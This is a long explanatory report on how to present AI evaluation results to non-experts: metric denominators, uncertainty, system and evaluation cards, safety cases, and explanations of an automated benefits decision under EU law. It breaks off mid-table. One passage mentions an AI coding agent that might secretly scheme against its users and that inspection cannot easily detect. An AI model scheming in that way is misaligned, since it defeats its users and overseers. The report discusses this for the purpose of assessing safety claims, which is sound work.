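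Describing a system's limits in advance has a weaker effect than its popularity might suggest. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was cancerous. Participants were in five groups that got different introductions, and one group saw examples in which slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo changed the prediction, though the skin was the same. On some measures, this group differed from people who saw no examples in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance. Their overall trust in the system didn't differ reliably once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference.

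The cases people saw appeared to matter far more than the introduction. They explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust strayed from the model's performance, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. Part of this difference may come from how the measure is calculated. If everyone trusts the model at about 70% whatever they see, people whose cases it got 70% right will look well calibrated, and the rest won't. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%. Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, since nobody told participants which predictions were right.

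### When the name of a measure misleads

Chatbot scores have the same problem with denominators. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, includes a "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge. In September 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This does not mean that the model makes up 51% of its answers, although most people would read it that way.

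The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong, got partly right or declined to answer. Suppose a model with a 51% rate gets 60 of 100 questions right. It then got about 20 questions wrong (51% of the remaining 40) and partly answered or declined to answer the other 20 or so.

Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which tops its ranking for knowledge, got 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12 questions in 100. Yet its hallucination rate works out at about 57%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it didn't get right, or 12 out of 21.

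The rate can rise as a model improves. For example, an old model might get 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and decline 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. A new model gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. It makes half as many mistakes, but its rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, much as the benefits tool that flags nobody scores 98% for accuracy. A small model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in the firm's rankings, at 8%, far below the 57% of Claude Fable 5.2.

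The measure itself is reasonable. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to test both models' knowledge and their ability to recognise gaps in it. Someone choosing a model for legal research has good reason to ask how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. But the measure needs a name such as "share of unknown answers that it guessed", and a lay reader would be better off with the plain counts: 60 right, 20 wrong, 20 partly answered or declined.

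A metric's name causes more confusion when several organisations use it for different things. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, cut it to 2% within hours and restored 4.2% by the next day. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. Both the 4.2% and the 51% could be right, because the tests differ, but outsiders can't work out what explains the gap. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's system card, the document that reports a model's tests, doesn't even give the number of questions.

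### Small samples and small groups

How far to trust a percentage depends on the number of test cases. The benefits tool caught 160 of 200 wrongful claims, or 80%. On another 200 wrongful claims, it would probably do slightly better or worse. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 74% to 85%.

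Suppose the department had tested the tool on only 500 claims, of which ten were wrongful, and the tool caught eight. The share caught would still be 80%, but the interval would run from 49% to 94%. The tool's overall accuracy would look quite precise, between 87% and 92%, because nearly all 500 claims were honest. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) warn in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* that a large test set can still contain very few of the cases that matter.

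The uncertainty in test scores can easily be larger than the difference between competing models. If one tool caught 160 of 200 wrongful claims and a rival caught 150, a buyer might prefer the first because of a difference that arose by chance. Two equally good tools would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time.

Few lay readers know what a confidence interval is, but the department can explain the uncertainty without one: "We tested the tool on only ten wrongful claims, and it caught eight. A tool that catches half of all wrongful claims would do at least this well in about one such test in 18."

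An interval reflects only the chance variation in which cases were sampled. If all the test claims came from one office, or from before a change in the rules, testing more of them would produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. A report should therefore state where the test cases came from next to the interval. Lovell and colleagues want test sets that are larger and also resemble the cases a model will be used on.

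Differences between groups need the same care. Suppose that, of the 9,800 honest claimants, the tool flags 720 of the 8,000 citizens and 260 of the 1,800 non-citizens. The overall error rate is 10%, but the rate is 9% for citizens and 14% for non-citizens. One could describe the gap as "non-citizens are 60% more likely to be wrongly flagged" or as "five more people in every 100". The first description sounds more alarming than the second, so it is best to print both, along with the two rates.

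With numbers this large, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the test had included only 90 honest non-citizens and the tool had flagged 13 of them, the rate would still be 14%, but the interval would run from about 9% to 23%. The tool might treat both groups alike, or it might flag non-citizens more than twice as often. Analysts would write "no significant difference", which many readers would take to mean that the tool is fair. It would be more accurate to write "too few people to tell".

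### What a test score leaves out

A score also depends on how the testers ran the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use to complete tasks) and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. OpenAI's announcement gave the higher figure. Forlini reports that the announcement carried a disclaimer that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", and that OpenAI acknowledges the product most people use may perform slightly differently. Someone deciding whether to buy that product needs a score from the settings they would get.

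A model's score can also change because the test was revised. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. The firm explains this beside the chart. It also reports that 86 models scored almost the same on its public questions as on its private ones, which is good evidence that few had memorised the public ones. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what changed about the assessment whenever they revise a score.

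Even a perfectly measured score describes only the model, not how well people perform when they use it. In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group that sorted the tissue images without AI. The people with AI help made more errors than this group, although a warning gave them some protection. The AI was right about most of the images, and nobody could have learned from any figure for its accuracy that people did better without it.

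### Choosing a format for each reader

These results are a reasonable basis for a first draft. But the participants were students and paid online participants, not claimants or regulators, so a publisher should still test its wording on its own readers.

A claimant needs one sentence that counts people in everyday words and answers the question she is likely to have: "Of every 100 people the tool flags, about 86 have done nothing wrong." The number of wrongful claims the tool misses can come later. She has little use for overall accuracy. An analogy is probably not worth the risk, because she may distrust the thing the tool is compared to, such as a weather forecast.

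An official reviewing a flagged claim should see how often flagged claims turn out to be wrongful when making the decision, not just in a training manual. The figure could be as simple as "About one in seven flagged claims turns out to be wrongful." The tool's record on similar claims would be more useful, if there are enough of them to calculate it. Showing officials their own record would also help, because people who overrate their own judgment may ignore good advice.

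Regulators compare many systems, so they need every supplier to calculate error rates using the same denominators. A regulator could require each supplier to report the share of honest people flagged and the share of flags that were correct, with uncertainty ranges, for every large group. It would also want the results of the existing process and of doing nothing alongside these figures. Otherwise a supplier could advertise the benefits tool as 89.8% accurate without mentioning that flagging no one would be 98% accurate.

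Auditors need the raw counts for each group at each cut-off score, the base rate in the test set, the model version and the settings. With these, they can check any percentage the publisher printed and calculate those it left out.

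## Writing the report: system cards, evaluation cards, safety cases and plain summaries

Outsiders mostly learn of a system's test results from documents its developer wrote. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would cover why the collectors gathered the data, whom the data describe, how they were collected and cleaned, and which uses the collectors advise against. With a completed datasheet for a fraud model's training data, a claimants' group could check whether the model had learned from ordinary applicants or only from people investigators already suspected.

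Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, a summary of a model in a page or two. The intended-use field lets readers notice when an organisation is using the model for a purpose its developer didn't intend. Results for each group can expose a problem that the average hides, and a description of the test data helps readers judge whether the tests resemble their own case.

A chatbot includes filters, tools and instructions as well as a model, so developers began to publish system cards, which also cover safeguards and the decision to release. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, published in 2025, ran to about 120 pages. The term "system card" has no fixed meaning. According to TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article, one company may use it for a description of an application's architecture and another for an account of a model family,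 its tests and its release. Someone who wants to compare two companies on one test has to find it in both documents, then work out whether the companies ran it the same way.

### What an Evaluation Card adds to a score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, tried to solve this problem by collecting published scores in one place and adding the context a reader needs. In their example, GPT-5 is reported to have scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The card traces that score through five levels: the MATH family of tests, the collection in which Artificial Analysis published the result, a version called MATH-500, its advanced questions, and the scoring rule (accuracy). The reported score therefore covers only the advanced questions in MATH-500.

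The card then adds four signals about the score:

1. Reproducibility: did the testers disclose enough settings for someone else to repeat the test?
2. Completeness: how much of the expected documentation exists?
3. Provenance: did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what known risks does the benchmark carry?
4. Comparability: did other people who reported this score use the same set-up, and did they get a similar result?

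Readers can choose either of two views of the same record. The research view lists each missing setting by name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, replaces that list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also states what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. The cards have no grades or pass marks.

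Software fills in most of the fields on the cards, because earlier schemes relied on developers to complete an extra form and few did. Conversion programs import results from a shared collection called Every Eval Ever. A language model drafts each benchmark's description from its paper and code pages, and an automated step checks the facts. Developers can add their own results, and the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the cards, provides a way to correct any record.

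When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings were usually the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders disclosed 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. For 98% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%.

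The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, equivalent to three of 28 fields. But the project had a drafted description for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks, so a blank field may mean only that the software hadn't found something the benchmark's creators published. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 100-question benchmark it amounts to five questions. The share of scores with missing settings also depends on which results the project has imported. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's website, gives 78% for a larger collection. The difference may reflect new data or a new definition rather than better reporting. Either way, nobody could repeat most of the tests from the collected record alone.

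Two scores may not be comparable even when their settings are fully reported, because the people who mark the answers also make choices. In a cybersecurity test, for example, someone has to decide whether to give a model partial credit for naming a related hacking group. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) therefore recommends a separate card for every scored task, giving its version and scoring method.

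### Guidance for the people who run the tests

Evaluation Cards can only organise what testers publish. The US standards agency, NIST, is trying to improve the tests and reports themselves. In January 2026 it released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, written mainly for technical staff. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: set objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, then analyse and report the results.

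Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice on reporting, which is to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions, release transcripts and qualify any claims. The Princeton researchers wanted more on reliability. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) with a 70% success rate might always fail the same 30% of tasks, or it might fail different ones each time. An organisation can plan around the first kind of agent much more easily, but it can't tell from a single run which kind it has. The researchers therefore run each task five times. They also found from transcripts that the most common violation by customer-service agents was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores didn't show.

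STREAM is a narrower checklist for developers who report tests of dangerous capabilities. Its first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks and sets out what outside experts need for a meaningful review (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025).

| | Evaluation Cards | NIST draft | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Software, with help from contributors | Whoever runs the test | The developer writing the report |
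| What it covers | Public benchmark results | Automated tests of language models | Chemical and biological benchmarks |
| Main readers | Researchers and policy staff | Technical staff | Developers and outside reviewers |
| Main limit for a non-expert | Cannot supply what nobody published | Assumes technical knowledge | Covers one area of risk |

None of these is enough for a city to decide whether to put a particular chatbot on its website. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer because it gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of real-world impact. They would still need to explain how the results justify a decision.

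### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous equipment, and developers of advanced AI are now adapting them. Under the standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and its owners must maintain it until they retire the system.

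Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. Claimants have one month to appeal against a decision, and someone given the wrong date could lose the chance to appeal. The city begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong: "Until 30 June, version 3 of the chatbot will give a wrong appeal deadline in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to English-language questions about deadlines."

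The city argues that the claim will hold if the test questions resemble real ones, the chatbot almost never got them wrong, and nobody changes the chatbot in the meantime. It then gives its evidence for each condition and the doubts that remain, which safety engineers call defeaters.

| What has to be true | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions resemble real ones | The city drew 3,000 at random from last year's online chats with staff | People may write differently to a machine |
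| The chatbot almost never got them wrong | Two benefits advisers checked every answer and found no wrong deadlines | Both advisers may have missed the same mistake |
| Nobody changes the chatbot | The supplier's contract forbids updates without a new test | The supplier may not count a new filter as an update |

The number of questions affects how much a perfect score proves. A chatbot that gives a wrong deadline in 1 of every 1,000 answers, on average, has only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a mistake. With 300 questions, the chance is about 74%, so a perfect score would prove very little.

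The city has to answer each doubt or admit that it can't. It could check 500 live answers a month, plant some wrong answers to see whether the advisers catch them, and rewrite the contract to define what counts as an update. It has no evidence about other languages, so the chatbot should give people who use them a phone number instead.

Non-experts can test much of this. A claimant can ask the chatbot about her own deadline and compare the answer with her decision letter. A welfare adviser can read a sample of the questions and might notice that none came from someone whose letter arrived late. Anyone can ask whether the claim is enough for the decision. Here it isn't, because a chatbot that always gives the correct deadline could still wrongly tell people that they have no grounds for appeal. The city would need a second claim about that.

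Other parts need expert judgment. A statistician should check that the 3,000 questions were a random sample and not the same few questions repeated. An engineer has to judge which changes to the supplier's software could alter the answers. Lay readers have almost no way to test some claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of an invented robotics company whose AI coding agent might be scheming, or secretly working against its users. Neither asking the agent nor looking at a sample of its code and finding nothing wrong would settle whether it was scheming.

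Barrett and colleagues worry that the official who signs a safety case may not understand it, especially now that AI can write a document that looks coherent. They propose that she make a separate case showing that she understands it. She would explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she didn't understand and whether that mattered. The city's official might have to predict how a change in the appeal rules would affect the chatbot's error rate. The researchers devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them. They also note that developers of advanced AI don't currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. The city would need one to build its own case on the supplier's evidence.

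### Why "the model refuses harmful requests" claims too much

A one-sentence summary of a safety case can leave out many of its careful qualifications. For example, "The model refuses harmful requests" is what linguists call a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or "97%" to limit it.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how broadly 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees interpret scientific findings worded in different ways. Participants saw 18 findings from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1,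 50 times each.

For generics, psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about 0.5 lower. ChatGPT-5's were about 0.25 higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's about 0.5 higher. Experts from other fields did not differ reliably from laypeople, so the caution seems to come from knowing the particular field. If the same is true in the field of AI, an engineer who writes a generic may have a much narrower claim in mind than her readers do.

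The study did not include claims about AI, and nearly all its laypeople had a bachelor's degree. But the sentence about harmful requests shows the same problem. Suppose the engineer knows from testing that version 4.1 refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests in English, each sent once, with a safety filter switched on. A parent could reasonably take the sentence to cover a teenager who rephrases the request twenty times, or another company's app that runs the model without the filter. Even in the test, 30 requests succeeded.

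Changing "refuses" to "refused" probably isn't enough, because the psychologists narrowed their reading of past-tense claims much more than laypeople did. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on AI safety documents, argues that readers must be able to see what the developer tested, against what comparison and threshold, with which safeguards, under what kind of attack, and with what uncertainty. A short summary can include most of this: "Version 4.1 refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests in English. We sent each request once, with the safety filter on. We have not tested what happens when someone keeps trying."

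Developers should also expect readers to give a long system card to a chatbot and ask for the main points. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 favoured an unqualified general statement in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% for people, most of whom preferred "this study suggests". A good official summary at least gives readers less reason to ask a chatbot for one.

### Keeping the short version faithful

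Different readers need different amounts of detail. TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* recommends a summary, a layer on methods and a layer of evidence that connects each important conclusion to its results. For the city's chatbot, the evidence layer would hold all 3,000 questions and answers with the advisers' marks. A regulator might read two pages with the claim, the table of doubts and the plan for monthly checks. A claimant would see this beside the chat window:

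"We tested this chatbot on 3,000 questions in English about appeal deadlines, and it gave no wrong dates. It can still make mistakes, so check the date on your decision letter. We have not tested whether it gives good advice on your chances of winning."

The last sentence follows TAIRC's advice to write "not evaluated" or "unknown" where evidence is missing, because readers may take silence for success.

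It helps to write the full report first and then check the summary against it in both directions. For each sentence in the summary, the writer finds the result behind it and asks whether a bad result would have forced a different sentence. "We tested the chatbot rigorously" fails this check because the city could have written it whatever the tests found. The writer then goes through the worst findings in the full report and includes any that would change a reader's decision, even if they make the summary less favorable.

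In an example from *MERCI Cards* (2026), a language model that wrote statistical reports scored 0.92 on average. But it would have failed on two qualities, comparing methods and describing limitations, if each quality had required at least 0.80. Someone who needs reports that are candid about their limitations should not have to look in an appendix to learn about the second failure. The card also records that the team had set no minimum scores in advance, although its own framework requires them.

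Some simplification is unavoidable, and Barrett and colleagues suggest judging a simplification by whether it is true enough for the decision at hand. They call those that pass "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. "The chatbot knows the appeal deadlines" may be true enough for a claimant who is about to check her letter, but not for a manager deciding whether to close the telephone helpline.

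### Complete forms that help nobody

A developer can fill in every field of a form without telling readers anything useful. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score measures whether documentation exists, not whether the work was rigorous. A form can also be better suited to the software than to the people reading it.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool designed to let technical experts, specialists in fields such as medicine, and compliance officers check language models without writing code. In one illustration, a compliance officer checks a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency. The tool splits each answer into separate claims, and a second language model checks every claim against the clinical guidance the chatbot retrieved. The share of supported claims is the "faithfulness" score. The officer also needs a score for whether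 the guidance was relevant, because an answer can score high on faithfulness even if the chatbot retrieved the wrong document.

This is a real gain for someone who would otherwise depend on the developer's own tests. But the officer ends up with a data file of scores and reasoning, which an auditor can use but a patient can't. In another illustration, Lucas and colleagues themselves misread a faithfulness score of 0.6 as meaning that three of five claims are unsupported, when by their own definition only two are. They verified that the tool calculates its standard measures correctly, but did not report a trial with compliance officers or other non-programmers.

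Missing negative results are harder to spot, since a form can be complete for every test it lists yet omit the tests that went badly. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) sets a better example by reporting four awkward results in an appendix, including a measurement bug that an audit had caught. It calls leaving them out "selection bias by silence". Outsiders can detect such omissions if the testers published their plan beforehand, but the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark in the Evaluation Cards collection. A developer could partly make up for this by listing every test it started, with a reason for each one it dropped.

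### A trial of third-party assurance

An outsider who writes the report has less reason to leave out bad news but may not get to see it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outside assessments and tried it on two real systems. They use "assurance" to mean examining both what a system does and how a team built and runs it.

The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. She interviews them about each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, and collects the data, code and documents. She then grades the team's methods and their results separately at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means she didn't get enough access to judge, which sensibly keeps readers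 from confusing a system that failed with one she couldn't assess.

The first trial involved a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Four interviews revealed that leaders had pushed for the project to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible, and had not properly consulted its intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model ultimately affected people but had no way to find out.

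An accuracy score would reveal neither problem, and an assessor could have caught the first before anyone built the tool. But the trials covered only half of the process. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they could not test whether the process works for judging results. They also ran the trials themselves, and part of their funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance.

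Six outside experts who saw a presentation of the process generally found it thorough and easy to learn. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes, and one could not "fathom" that any organisation they had worked with would volunteer for it. Time was another obstacle, since each interview took one to two hours.

Some staff without technical backgrounds struggled with the questions. One housing worker said the questions were so far from how they normally thought that their answers might not have helped, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. Kim and colleagues, who interviewed no one in need of housing, recommend that assessors learn to rephrase questions for each person. Someone waiting for a home may have little to say about "problem formulation" but can describe what they asked for, what they were offered and how long it took.

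## Explaining a single decision to the person it affects

A system card or safety case describes how a system performs in general, but someone whose benefit payment is late wants to know why the department held back her claim and what she can do about it.

### What people ask

In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with little or no experience of AI questioned a researcher about a system that might affect them. Half considered an algorithm, never used in practice, that Austria's public employment agency had commissioned to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The others considered a wristband that raises the alarm when an older person falls. The participants included jobseekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each had 30 minutes to ask questions before voting on whether to adopt the system. Halfway through, the researcher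 gave them a list of questions that an earlier study had collected from AI developers and designers.

| What participants asked about | Number of questions | Already on the engineers' list? |
|---|---|---|
| Why anyone wants the system, who is responsible, what will follow | 69 | No |
| How people will use it, and how it fits into existing work | 89 | No |
| The training data | 43 | Mostly |
| How the system works and where it goes wrong | 187 | Mostly |

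The last figure exaggerates people's interest in the system's inner workings, because they asked many of those questions only after seeing the list, and some questions repeated it word for word. Before that, they asked more about what the system was for and how it would work in practice. One jobseeker wanted to see any analysis of them and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?"

People and engineers did share an interest in which facts an algorithm used and why. Participants who discussed the employment algorithm asked 28 questions about this, mostly before they saw the list of facts. The answers could change their minds. A job counsellor who asked what "regional labour market" meant learned that it also stood in for where a jobseeker lived, and called that "quite discriminatory".

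Only six questions were about how a system would handle a particular case. But these people were voting on a system, and none of them had just lost a payment because of it. A claimant who had would presumably ask about her own case first.

Engineers usually explain only how far each input moved the score. This may not help much. Schmude and colleagues cite an earlier study of an automated financial adviser, in which explanations from SHAP, one of the best-known methods, neither improved users' understanding nor helped them judge when to trust the advice.

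### Dividing up a score

Suppose the benefits tool has flagged a claimant called Ana. The tool gives each claim a score, and the department checks every claim that scores 60 or more. Ana's scored 62. The formula, invented for this example, is:

score = 16 + 5 × moves + 4 × rent + 8 × missing documents − 0.5 × months in job − 3 × years of correct claims

Moves are changes of address in the past three years, and rent is in hundreds of euros a month.

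Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. The engineer first chooses what to compare Ana's claim with, here the average claim, which scores 40. For each input, she subtracts the average value *a* from Ana's value *x* and multiplies the difference by the input's weight *w* in the formula, giving a contribution of *w*(*x* − *a*).

| Input | Ana | Average | Weight | Effect on score |
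|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 3 | 1 | +5 | +10 |
| Rent (hundreds of euros) | 9 | 7 | +4 | +8 |
| Months in job | 2 | 14 | −0.5 | +6 |
| Missing documents | 1 | 0.5 | +8 | +4 |
| Years of correct claims | 4 | 2 | −3 | −6 |

The effects add up to 22, which is exactly the gap between 40 and 62.

Few real models are this simple, because one input often changes the effect of another. For example, the tool might add six points only to claims with both a new job and a missing document. SHAP handles this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes. Whichever of the two facts comes second adds all six points, so each gets an average of three. An older method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the claim, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula like Ana's to the results.

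SHAP and LIME are post-hoc methods, which means they are separate from the model and explain its output after the model produces it. In their general forms, they need only black-box access, unlike methods that read a model's activations.

### Finding a change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly because a company can provide them without publishing its model.

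To find one for Ana, the engineer holds four of the inputs fixed and alters the fifth until the score drops below 60. She then does the same for each of the others:

| If this had been different | Ana's score would have been |
|---|---|
| Two moves instead of three | 57 |
| Rent of €840 instead of €900 | 59.6 |
| Seven months in her job instead of two | 59.5 |
| No missing documents | 54 |
| Five years of correct claims instead of four | 59 |

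Choosing the smallest of these changes means comparing €60 of rent with a change of address. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If rents typically vary by €200 and the number of moves by one, the rent change is 60/200 = 0.3 and the move is 1, so the rent change is smaller.

It is also useless to Ana, because the calculation treats her rent and her number of moves as independent. To pay less rent she would probably have to move, which would raise her number of moves to four and her score to 64.6.

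The two changes worth telling her about are the missing document, because she can send it, and the number of moves, because the department may have miscounted them.

### The letter

With both methods done, the department could write:

> Dear Ana, we have held back your housing benefit while we check your claim. A computer tool picked your claim for checking. We use the tool to find mistakes before people run up debts, but of every 100 people it picks, about 86 have done nothing wrong. The tool gives each claim a score, and we check those that score 60 or more. Yours scored 62, and the average is 40. Four facts raised your score compared with an average claim: you have moved three times in three years, your rent is €900 a month, you started your job two months ago, and we don't have your tenancy agreement. Your four years of correct claims lowered it. The tool would not have picked your claim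 if we had your tenancy agreement, or if you had moved twice instead of three times. Please check these facts, and call Lena Hofer on the number below if one is wrong or if you can send the agreement. She will score your claim again the same day, and if it scores under 60 we will pay you. Otherwise she will decide your claim herself by 14 June. You can tell her why you disagree, and you can appeal against her decision.

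The letter leaves out the weights, which Ana doesn't need, and gives the facts exactly as the department recorded them. If a clerk entered the same move twice, Ana can spot the mistake when she reads that she moved "three times in three years", but she couldn't have spotted it from "low residential stability", a name an engineer might well have given the input.

The counterfactual is useful because the department offers to score the claim again. However, the counterfactual describes the model as it was on the day of the decision. If the department retrained the model the following week, a complete file might no longer be enough. The department should therefore honour the old model's result for people who act on its letter.

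### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A woman called CK in the judgment wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for the reasoning, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had done enough.

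CK went back to court. An expert there recommended giving her the data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the result. The Viennese judges asked the CJEU how much of this the law required.

The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. It reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people give their side and contest the decision, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to serve that purpose. Ana couldn't use even her one-line formula without the cut-off and her own data, and a real model may have millions of weights.

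A company must instead describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court added that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. It also suggested that the Viennese judges could accept an account of how much the result would have changed with different data. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require one.

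Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore never get the formula, but the company can no longer decide alone whether to withhold it. This is a sensible compromise, provided the regulator has someone who can understand what the company hands over.

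The GDPR right may not help Ana, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and an official makes the final decision on her claim. In an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*). Ana could argue that her department relies on the flag in the same way when it holds back every flagged payment before anyone has looked at the file, but she might lose because a benefit isn't a contract.

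The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed cases. *Article 86*, in the official text published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in an organisation's decision based on its output, and of the decision's main elements. The system's use must be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

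The starting date of the right in Article 86 is confusing. In its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers that they would have this right from 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86 itself. However, when the change was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so the article has no practical effect before then.

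Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. Ana may have to wait longer, because the Act applies to systems already in use by then only after a significant change in their design. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the article will have limited practical impact because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, is more optimistic but calls for official guidelines. It argues that organisations should explain significant decisions without being asked, and that an explanation should give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law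 and complain about it. That is more than Ana's letter provides, since it leaves out whether the department checked the tool for bias.

### How accurate explanations can mislead

The attribution in Ana's letter depends on comparing her with an average claim. Some methods start from a blank claim instead, with every input set to zero. By the formula, a blank claim scores 16, so the engineer now has 46 points to divide up:

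| Input | Compared with the average claim | Compared with a blank claim |
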